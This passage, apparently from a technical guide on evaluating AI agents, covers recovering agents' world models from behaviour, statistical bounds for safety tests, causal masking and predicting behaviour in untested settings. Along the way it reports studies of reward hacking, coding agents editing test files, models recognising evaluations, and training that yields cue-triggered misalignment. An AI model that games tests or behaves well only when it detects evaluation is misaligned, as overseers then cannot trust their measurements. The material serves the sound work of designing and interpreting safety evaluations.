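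### Imperfect agents and unknown goals

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. Suppose it sometimes takes a path that is worse than the best one by up to 0.2 on average. In the hot-day test it could then switch anywhere between q = 0.2 and q = 0.3, and the tester's estimate of r could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.5. On cold days the estimate could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.25. These ranges don't overlap, so she can still tell that the weather matters. If the agent's choices can be worse by up to 0.5, the ranges widen to 0.27–0.8 and 0.13–0.4. These overlap, so she may no longer be able to tell.

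Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general. For small losses, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's permitted loss. The recovered graph omits weak causal links, but a careful tester never adds a false one. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables, one of which might cause the other. Even when the permitted loss was 30% of the original difference between the agent's two options, the method got the causal structure right in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for a random guess between the two possible directions.

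The tester has to know what the agent wants, which is a serious limitation because a trained policy may have learned the wrong goal. Suppose the agent values the ice cream at 5 instead of 10, and correctly believes that the person is in the river on 40% of hot days. The short path's advantage is then 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so the agent switches at q = 0.5. A tester who assumes that the agent values the ice cream at 10 will calculate that the agent expects the person to be in the river on only 20% of hot days, and will mistake an unexpected goal for a false belief.

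The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of an image classifier but not of an agent that can push people into rivers. The original proof therefore doesn't cover any case in which a policy acts through a protected variable. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified the proof and expected the result to hold without it. The survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that addresses this gap, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

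### Asking an agent to pursue different goals

Changing an agent's environment is often harder than giving it a new instruction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that accept many goals. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that its actions can change that state, so this result does cover agents that act through other variables.

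The tester gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met, and its action shows which one it thinks it is more likely to achieve. For example, she could ask the mouse to try to step right 100 times and to aim for either at most k slips or more than k, signalling its choice with its first move. If the mouse slips a quarter of the time, its choice should change when k is about 25. She can therefore infer how slippery the ice is from the value of k at which the choice changes.

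The accuracy depends on how long a sequence of goals the agent can handle. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent that can handle 51 subgoals. The same guarantee holds for an agent that does only half as well as possible if it can handle 101. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the optimal agent's error could be as large as 0.02, so we might not be able to tell from its choices that the event can happen at all. A rare opportunity to tamper with a grader could therefore be missing from the recovered model.

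Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theoretical guarantee useless. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The method reveals nothing about agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without knowing how likely its actions are to lead to each state. A recommender that counts only the next click may be close to this case, so its choices could reveal little about how it affects its users.

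*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, and shows that it also holds for less general agents. It also shows that recovery fails if every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy then doesn't depend on how states follow one another, so the agent's choices contain no information about those transitions. The paper points out that the goals in the original proof require an agent to judge which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, rather than to move around the world intelligently.

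The recovered model has two further limits that matter for a protected variable. First, it predicts how one state follows another, but it doesn't show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. If a tester measures a user's opinions and clicks at the same moment, she can't tell from the model whether opinions cause clicks or clicks cause opinions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Second, they stress that finding a model encoded in a policy doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An agent's choices may reveal that it has the information that shoving moves people, without showing that it shoves them for that reason.

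The proof recovers a causal model of the true environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds there. If a tester assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. This could supply the subjective model that Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires, but the tester would still have to find out the agent's goals.

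### What researchers have run

Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not run their procedure on a trained system. In Richens and Everitt's simulations, a program calculated the agents' best choice and then added permitted errors. The 2025 experiments used agents that learned from data, but in a very small world. Verma and Srivastava tested working planning agents and simulators, but their method doesn't test for aims. None of these papers applies its method to a deployed recommender or a language model.

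The simulated news site that Farquhar and colleagues used would be a practical place to start, because it has few relevant variables and its networks are easy to retrain. A tester could stop articles from changing readers' interests, retrain the networks with many random seeds, and compare their recommendations with those of networks trained normally. She would have to show both groups the same readers, because readers whose interests never shift would receive different recommendations even from the same network.

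If the recommendations differed, she could make clicks independent of readers' interests and repeat the comparison. If the difference then disappeared, that would suggest that interests mattered to the training process only as a way to get clicks. The networks in the repeated comparison would have nothing useful to learn about which article to show, so she would need enough seeds to tell a real difference from random variation.

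## Reading the results

The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest difference the tester needs to detect. Results vary by chance, because policies sample their actions, simulators draw random events and training starts from random numbers. The tester has to decide whether chance could explain any gap between conditions in how often unwanted actions occur. If she finds no gap, she has to work out how large a difference she could have missed.

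### Stating a bound

Suppose a coding agent edits its test file in 6 of 300 runs when the visible tests determine its score, and in 3 of 300 runs when hidden tests do. The rates are 2% and 1%, so the difference is 1 percentage point. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 300 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting such errors whenever two language models are compared. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from about −0.9 to 2.9 points. It includes zero, so the tester has not detected a difference. But it also includes 2.9 points, so she can't say that there is no difference.

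To claim that any difference is negligible, she needs bounds on what counts as negligible. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, which tests whether the true difference could be above the upper bound or below the lower one. The test rejects both possibilities at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies within the bounds. With bounds of ±2 points, the coding agent's result is inconclusive, because its 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6.

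If she ran ten times as many episodes and got the same rates, the 95% interval would be 0.4 to 1.6 points and the 90% interval would be 0.5 to 1.5. She would have detected a difference and shown that it is smaller than 2 points. If only an increase would be harmful, she needs to check only the upper end of the interval.

She should choose the bound before seeing the results, as Lakens recommends in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). Otherwise she could see an interval ending at 2.6 and set the bound at 3 points to fit it. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the bound on the size of effect that would change a practical decision, or the size that a proposed explanation would require. For example, if muscle would have to become more acidic by 0.3 pH units to explain a loss of force, a bound of 0.1 is strict enough to rule out that explanation.

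The same reasoning applies to the person on the riverbank. A policy that shoves him into the water and takes the short path gains 10 through his position. If it does this in 1% of episodes, its average gain is 0.1. A developer who wants to rule out shoving at that rate therefore needs to bound the average gain below 0.1, even though 0.1 may look negligible beside a return of 10.

The bound also determines how many runs she needs. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. For the coding agent, that is 2.8 percentage points, so 300 runs per condition were unlikely to reveal a 1-point difference. An 80% chance of distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs per condition. Halving the detectable difference takes roughly four times as many runs.

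Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the tester uses the same 300 starting situations and random numbers in both conditions, and the three runs with edits under hidden tests also have edits under visible tests. Then only three runs change between conditions, and the interval narrows to about −0.1 to 2.1 points, though this approximation is rough with so few changes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

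A bound applies only to the tested configuration. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) finetuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, a version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same two versions differed by 30 points.

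### When the unwanted action never occurs

Suppose a tester changes the protected variable in 300 independent runs and the policy's action never changes. If the action changes at rate p, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the rate could still be as high as about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have seen no adverse events in n patients. They take 3/n as the upper limit, which gives 1% here.

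If the true rate is 0.1%, 300 runs will all be clean 74% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that getting this probability below 5% takes about 3,000 runs at that rate, and about 30,000 at a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur also derives the number of runs from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the rate is either 1% (unsafe) or 0.5% (acceptable), and the tester initially considers them equally likely. If deploying an unsafe policy would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, she should deploy only if the test results make the lower rate at least 100 times as likely as the higher one. That takes 915 clean runs. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

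These calculations assume that she would recognise an unwanted action if it occurred. Kaplan's automated classifier labelled only 77% of known harmful medical answers as harmful. At that detection rate, if none of 300 answers were flagged, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 1.3%, not 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to correct for an imperfect judge by comparing the judge's reported failure rate with an adjusted cut-off.

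The test also has to distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones. If an attempt to provoke tampering succeeds against 90% of unsafe policies and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe policy as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 85% of safe policies, perhaps because the judge mistakes ordinary edits for tampering, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe policy. Kaur therefore asks testers to report both rates, and to measure the rate for unsafe policies on a model known to have the problem. These rates don't account for a policy that recognises the test, or for a rare trigger that the test didn't include.

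### What counts as one observation

The 1% figure assumed 300 independent runs. If the runs instead came from 30 situations with 10 runs each, and runs of the same situation always gave the same result, the tester would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

Usually runs of the same situation agree only partly. If there are m runs per situation and their correlation is ρ, n runs are worth about

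n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.171, they were worth about 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects survived the correction.

Extra samples from the same situation soon stop helping, because their effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model were worth only one or two independent ratings. Repetition is still useful for learning what a policy does in one situation. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single response differed from the majority verdict of 20 responses for about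 7.5% of prompts.

Runs from the same situation are correlated, so the tester can average the runs from each situation and analyse the averages, as Miller suggests for repeated answers to the same question. Kaur would count 100 messages to a model as only one trial if the tester chose each message in response to the last answer.

Testing a claim about one frozen policy requires many situations but no second training run. If the claim is about what a training process favours, each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes are tested afterwards. Suppose a researcher retrains a policy with and without a link between shoving and the person's position, using three pairs of seeds, and the rate of shoving is higher with the link by 2, 5 and 8 percentage points. The average difference is 5 points, but with only three pairs the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 12.5.

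Differences between seeds can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of a small Llama model the same way, and their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs that differed only in their seed were up to 7.7 points apart, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe it tested.

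An average over seeds can also hide runs in which the effect reverses. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a training method that reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but increased it in about a fifth of runs. Those runs matter, as well as the average, to a developer planning to train one model.

### Testing many variables

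A tester who runs independent tests on 20 variables that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's procedure corrects for this. She sorts the p-values (each is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the variable had no effect) from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

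The correction makes real effects harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when missing one could be dangerous. It is therefore better to name the protected variable in advance and test it separately, then use the other 19 to find leads to confirm on fresh runs. Kaplan followed a similar plan. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and found the clearest shifts in two, although the overall score had not moved. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two, and the estimated effect on self-interest fell from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal when an effect is chosen for retesting because it looked large.

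Claiming that all 20 effects are below their bounds requires each effect to pass its own test but requires no correction for multiple testing.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a tester changes simulated users' opinions from mild to hardened. For half of the users, the chance that a recommender shows a divisive post rises from 30% to 70%. For the other half, it falls from 70% to 30%. The average chance is 50% before and after, so the average effect is zero, even though the change in opinions shifts the chance by 40 percentage points for every user.

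With 300 runs divided equally between the two halves and the two kinds of opinion, the effect in each half would be 40 points, give or take 15, which is easy to detect. But the tester has to divide the users by the right trait. If the halves differ in their interests and she divides them by age, the effects may still cancel within every age group.

If she doesn't know how to divide them, she can run the policy many times for each user and measure the size of each change, ignoring its direction. Chance alone makes these sizes greater than zero, so she should compare them with the differences between two batches of runs in which she changed nothing.

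### Causal masking

An optimiser can produce cancelling effects even if nobody intends it. *Masked Unfairness* (Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) studies a regulator who requires that a protected attribute have no average effect on decisions. It calls the result causal masking and illustrates it with a university that wants as many of its admitted students as possible to graduate.

Let x be the department and p the applicant's group, either 0 or 1. A share πₓₚ of applicants belong to each combination, a fraction γₓₚ of them would graduate, and the university admits a fraction αₓₚ. It chooses the admission rates to maximise

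Σ πₓₚ γₓₚ αₓₚ

while filling a fixed share ρ of places, so that Σ πₓₚ αₓₚ = ρ, and satisfying the regulator's condition

Σ P(x)(αₓ₁ − αₓ₀) = 0,

where P(x) is the share of applicants in department x. Everything is linear in the admission rates, so a standard linear program finds the best policy. A stricter regulator would require αₓ₁ = αₓ₀ in every department.

Here is their example for 300 applicants and 30 places:

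| Department | Group | Applicants | Would graduate | Masked policy admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minority | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| A | majority | 180 | 50% | 0 |
| B | minority | 80 | 25% | 0 |
| B | majority | 20 | 100% | 20 |

In department A, majority applicants are 50 percentage points less likely than minority applicants to get in. In department B, they are 100 percentage points more likely. Department A has twice as many applicants, so the average effect is (2/3)(−50) + (1/3)(100) = 0. The policy therefore satisfies the regulator even though it treats the groups very differently in both departments.

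Under the averaged rule, the university admits 30 students and 25 graduate. No policy could do better, because only 20 applicants are certain to graduate and the others have at most an even chance. Under the strict rule, which requires equal treatment within each department, the university's best option is to give all 30 places to department A at equal rates, and only 15 students graduate. The university therefore has a strong reason to prefer the averaged rule, which produces 10 more graduates.

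This can happen without the university intending it. The averaged rule imposes one equation in total, while the strict rule imposes one for each department. With ten departments and a fixed number of places, an optimiser can vary the admission rates in 18 independent ways under the averaged rule and in 9 under the strict one. Among the extra options, it will often find a policy that scores higher on its objective, which doesn't favour equal treatment.

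A policy gains from masking when the best department for one group isn't the best for the other, which becomes more likely as the number of departments grows. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri overstate this when they say that a policy gains from masking in almost every case where the groups are spread unevenly across departments, or where graduation rates within a group differ between departments. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally spread across two departments, and department A has the higher graduation rate for both. The averaged rule then gives each group half of the places, and both groups' best candidates are in department A, so the best policy treats the groups equally. It would still do so if the numbers were slightly different.

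The same thing could happen with a protected variable in training. If developers penalise a recommender for the average change in users' opinions, training may produce one that hardens some users' opinions and softens others'. A penalty on each user's change would prevent this, but the recommender would probably get fewer clicks.

Masking is hard to detect from decisions alone because the tester has to divide her data. Suppose she has 3,000 decisions, split equally between two groups, and about half are approvals. She has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 5 percentage points. If she divides the decisions into 30 categories of 100, an effect within one category has to be about 28 points for her to have the same chance of detecting it, or about 40 points after Holm's correction.

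Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri tested this with a simulated parole policy built from ProPublica's COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants. The policy released at least 10% of defendants and minimised reoffending within two years. They gave the tests more and more decisions until one of them rejected the policy as unfair. Rejecting the masked policy took more than five times as many decisions as rejecting a policy that used minority status without any constraint. The test for an average effect helped little, because it needed about as many decisions to reject the masked policy as to reject a fair one by chance.

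They use Holm's procedure instead of combining the evidence from all categories because, they argue, a positive effect in one category must be offset by a negative one elsewhere. But offsetting effects don't make the decisions in different categories statistically dependent. If the decisions are independent, a tester can square each category's effect, measured in standard errors, and add up the squares. With 10-point effects in all 30 categories, this test would detect the masking about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for Holm's procedure.

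The paper recommends regulating the model rather than its decisions. A tester who can run the policy is in a much better position than a regulator who has only records. She can generate as many cases as she needs in every category, or read off the policy's action probabilities. She can also change only the protected variable in a case and compare the results.

### False positives and false negatives

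More runs reduce random error, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Four problems of this kind need different follow-up tests.

| Problem | Usual error | What the tester sees | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention changes something else too | false positive | behaviour changes although the policy doesn't use the variable | make the same side changes but leave the variable alone |
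| The policy has a backup route to the same outcome | false negative | return stays the same under the clamp | block each route separately, then both together |
| The policy cannot notice the clamp | false negative | actions stay the same | measure return, or retrain with the clamp in place |
| The measure is insensitive | false negative | nothing changes, even in a policy known to depend on the variable | use a finer measure and repeat the check on the known policy |

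Kaplan ran into side changes when testing whether the content of a model's reasoning affected its answers. In one version, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers were about the trip. Kaplan set these results aside and used repeated dots or a repeated neutral sentence instead, and the model answered normally. A side change can also offset a real effect and produce a false negative, so the control is worth running even if the first test shows no effect.

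A backup route can make a test misleading. Suppose the agent by the river can also reach the ice cream by laying a plank around the person. It earns 10 if the tester only holds the person in place or only removes the plank. If she does both, it has to take the long path and earns 1. Either test alone would suggest that the policy gains nothing from the blocked route. Replaying its original actions with the person held in place would reveal the gain if the policy normally uses only one route, but not if it always prepares both.

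An insensitive measure is harder to recognise, because the data may look clean and consistent. Kaplan had a second language model rate answers from 1 to 7, and 97% of the answers from the model trained on correct advice scored 7. Scores this high leave little room to detect that another model is better, and the scale may also miss small declines. Harder questions, on which the starting model scores nearer the middle, could reveal change in either direction, but scores near the middle also vary more, so the test would need more questions.

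The tester should check the measure on a policy that depends on the variable only about as much as the smallest dependence she wants to detect. With reasoning on, Kaplan's test easily detected the model trained entirely on harmful advice, but not the one trained on 75% harmful advice. In the river problem, the tester could make such a policy by altering the one under test so that it barges in a random 1% of episodes. If her test can't distinguish this altered policy from the original, a clean result for the original doesn't rule out barging at that rate.

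## What the tests imply for untested settings

A tester who runs enough episodes will eventually catch a policy that barges in a random 1% of them, but she may never catch one that barges only when the person on the path is holding an umbrella. If one situation in 1,000 includes an umbrella, the probability that 1,000 randomly chosen tests include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If she tests only in dry weather, she will miss the umbrella cases however many tests she runs.

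Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far a rare cue can mislead a tester who sees only what a system does. Suppose the cue appears in a share ε of tests and a share δ of situations in real use, and that it raises the average harm by L on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method she uses to estimate the risk from m random tests, there is some system for which her expected error is at least

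(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose owner drives only in snow. Suppose the car always crashes in snow and never otherwise, so δ and L are both 1. If snow appears in 1 of 1,000 tests, the error in the estimated crash rate can still be 9 percentage points after 1,000 tests. If snow never appears in the tests, the error can be 25 points no matter how many tests there are.

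### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Researchers first studied such cues by planting them on purpose, in backdoor attacks. More recent work shows that ordinary training can produce them by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, follow up a 2025 finding that language models finetuned to write insecure code also start giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad training data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80% harmless recipes, then asked it pairs of similar questions. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

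The effect was larger with code. Models trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Finetuning on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not fully remove the misalignment either.

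This can happen even when the training data contains no harmful examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They argue that developers assemble training data from separate sets, each with its own style and purpose, and that models learn to associate each set's style with its behaviour. A question phrased like a false claim can then get a rebuttal even if the claim is true.

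Some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this distinction inside six models with published parameters. It compared each model's internal activity on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator, then used the difference to sort other prompts. At the best layer, this separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test gave no sign that it had recognised a test.

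The conversations and the test questions also differ in subject and style, which may explain some of the separation. The result doesn't show that the models behaved differently when tested. But if a policy left its grader's files alone only when it recognised a test, those tests would show no tampering.

### When past behaviour rules out an action

An agent can be hard to predict even if it hasn't learned to rely on odd cues. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that always makes the decision with the highest expected utility under its internal causal model of the world. They ask what an observer who has watched the agent in one setting can conclude about its choices in another.

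An agent is grounded in a setting if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables, P_d is their true distribution under decision d, and P̂_d is the agent's model of that distribution. A grounded agent can still be wrong about the effects of intervening on a variable other than its decision.

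Suppose someone now fixes the protected variable Z at the value z, and the agent knows this. Utility Y lies between 0 and 1. The agent's preference gap between decisions a and b is

Δ = Ê[Y | do(Z = z), a] − Ê[Y | do(Z = z), b],

where Ê is an average in the agent's model. If the gap is positive, the agent prefers a to b. The observer can't see the model, so she has to consider every model that fits what she has observed. If the gap is positive in all of them, she knows the agent won't choose b. The agent is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision like this, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

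The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Where Z happened to take the value z without any intervention, the observer knows how each decision turned out. For all other cases she has to allow for the worst, which is that with Z fixed, a would yield 0 and b would yield 1. She can rule out b only if some a comes out ahead even then. If utility is either 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before deciding, the condition is

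P_a(Z = z, Y = 1) − [P_b(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_b(Z ≠ z)] > 0.

If the agent observes some context c first, let S_d = E_d[Y | c, z] × P_d(c, z). The condition is then

S_a / [P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)] − [S_b + 1 − P_b(z)] / [P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0.

If no pair of decisions satisfies the condition, the observer can't rule out any decision. For any two decisions, the first is better under some model that fits all her observations, and the second is better under another such model.

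### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell them apart. The agent knows how often each treatment works and how often each blood pressure occurs. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

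The table shows two internal models the agent might have, M and N. In each pair, the first number is the outcome under treatment A and the second under treatment B. A 1 means the patient recovers.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual result (A, B) | Z fixed at 1, model M (A, B) | Z fixed at 1, model N (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
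| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different ones for the other three types, because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. Before the second drug, an agent with either model would prescribe B. Afterwards, an agent with model M would still prescribe B, but one with model N would switch to A.

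Under B, 40% of patients had Z = 1 and recovered. Under A, 20% had Z = 1 and recovered, and 60% had Z = 0. The theorem implies that the gap in favour of B is at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A is at least 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither bound is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observations still narrow the possibilities, since without them both bounds would be −1.

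In this example, no pattern of recoveries could have let the observer rule out a treatment. If the decision doesn't affect Z and the agent observes nothing else, one treatment can beat the other by at most P(Z = z) in the cases the observer has seen, and she has to allow for a loss of 1 − P(Z = z) in the rest. She can therefore rule out a treatment only if Z = z more than half the time, and here Z = z for 40% of patients.

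The river problem is worse in this respect. If each plan is treated as a single decision and the rewards are divided by 10, the long path is worth 0.1 and barging followed by the short path is worth 1. Now suppose the person can't be moved. The observer has seen what the long path earns when he stays where he is, but she has never seen him stay on the path after a shove. In the agent's model, barging could then be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the gap in favour of the long path is somewhere between −0.9 and 0.1. The agent's behaviour fits both a model in which barging earns the reward because it moves the person and one in which it earns the reward wherever he ends up. The tester needs a clamp because watching the agent barge, however often, would not distinguish these models.

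### How more information changes the bounds

Experiments in several settings reduce the number of cases for which the observer has to assume the worst. Suppose an intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet at 1. Blood pressure is 1 in half of patients and diet is 1 in 80%, independently, so both are 1 in 40%. Suppose also that B cures all of these patients and A cures none. From ordinary observations, the observer can conclude only that B's cure rate minus A's under the intervention is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so she can't rule out A. If an experiment fixes blood pressure at 1 and the same pattern holds, she sees the relevant combination in 80% of patients. The difference is then at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she can rule out A.

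Bellot and colleagues prove that such experiments never loosen the bounds. The agent must also be grounded in the experimental settings, so it isn't enough for the observer to know the results.

All of this assumes that everyone knows what will change. If the agent learns only that something has altered how blood pressure arises, the observer can't rule out any decision, and every preference gap could be as low as −1. This is because the observer can't work out from past behaviour which model the agent has or what it guesses about the change. In the medical example, if the agent has model N and thinks that only type 3 patients now have a blood pressure of 1, it expects A to work every time and B never for a patient with that blood pressure. With model M and the same belief about who has this blood pressure, it expects the reverse.

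Knowing part of what changed restores some predictability. Suppose the agent moves to an older population in which Z = 1 for 90% of patients instead of 40%, and both the agent and the observer know this. For patients with Z = 1, the bound on the gap in favour of B is −0.55, but the bound in favour of A is still −1.

Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Under the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision d is counterfactually fair to someone in group z₀ if the agent expects the same utility as it would if that person had belonged to group z₁. They define the fairness gap as

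Υ = Ê[Y under d, had the group been z₁ | z₀, c] − Ê[Y under d | z₀, c].

The observer can estimate the second term from what happened to people in group z₀. She can't observe how the same people would have fared as members of the other group, which is the first term, so that term could be anything from 0 to 1. If loans to women have an average utility of 0.7, the gap is between −0.7 and 0.3.

This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. The observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the agent's decisions are unfair by its own predictions, or that they are nearly fair. Changing the gender in an applicant's file, as Chockler and Halpern's regulator does, tests only how the system responds to gender, not what it predicts would have happened to a woman had she been a man.

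### Relaxing the assumptions

Real policies may not have a consistent causal model, choose optimally, or pursue the utility that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions. In the table, a lower number means the observer knows less.

| Assumption | Smallest gap in favour of B | Smallest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's probabilities are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
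| Agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Agent's goal may have no relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

They estimated the second row by sampling probabilities close to the observed ones. The worst case under their definition is slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, because the probability of each relevant outcome can fall by 0.1 unless it is already zero.

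Even if the proxy never misses a recovery, the bound for B would still be −0.6 instead of −0.4, because the agent might count some ill patients as recovered. An observer who is completely wrong about the goal, as someone might be with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, can't use the bounds.

An agent that doesn't always choose the best option may ignore small differences. If it rejects b only when a is better by more than λ, the smallest possible gap must exceed λ, instead of zero, to rule out b. In the diet example, the bound of 0.6 would still rule out treatment A if λ were 0.2.

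The assumption of a causal model is harder to relax. The proof by Richens and Everitt supports it for agents that adapt well to many changes, but a policy that barges out of habit may not adapt at all, and the theorems don't apply to it. Dropping the assumption allows more kinds of behaviour, so the bounds are best seen as the most an observer could learn about a well-behaved agent. The bounds also assume unlimited data and no feedback. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, as it is between a recommender and its users.

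### Ways to extend the evidence

The most direct solution is to test the policy in the setting where people will use it. If the medical agent will treat patients who take the second drug, a tester can see what it prescribes to simulated patients who take that drug, instead of predicting it. To do this, she has to know about the setting in advance and reproduce it accurately.

Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that does this with a new model before its release. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of risk and made the model less likely to recognise a test. However, users wrote the old messages in reply to an older model, so the messages can't show how users would react to the new one. This method therefore can't measure whether the new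 model gains by changing users' preferences.

Even a perfectly realistic test is much smaller than a deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) build on earlier work on rare failures in self-driving systems and image classifiers. They estimate the probability that a model will do something harmful on each test prompt, even if it never does so in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Suppose the highest is about 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Under their rule, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

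In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts and that risk rises smoothly from one prompt to the next. If only the presence of an umbrella affects whether a policy barges, tests without umbrellas won't reveal the danger.

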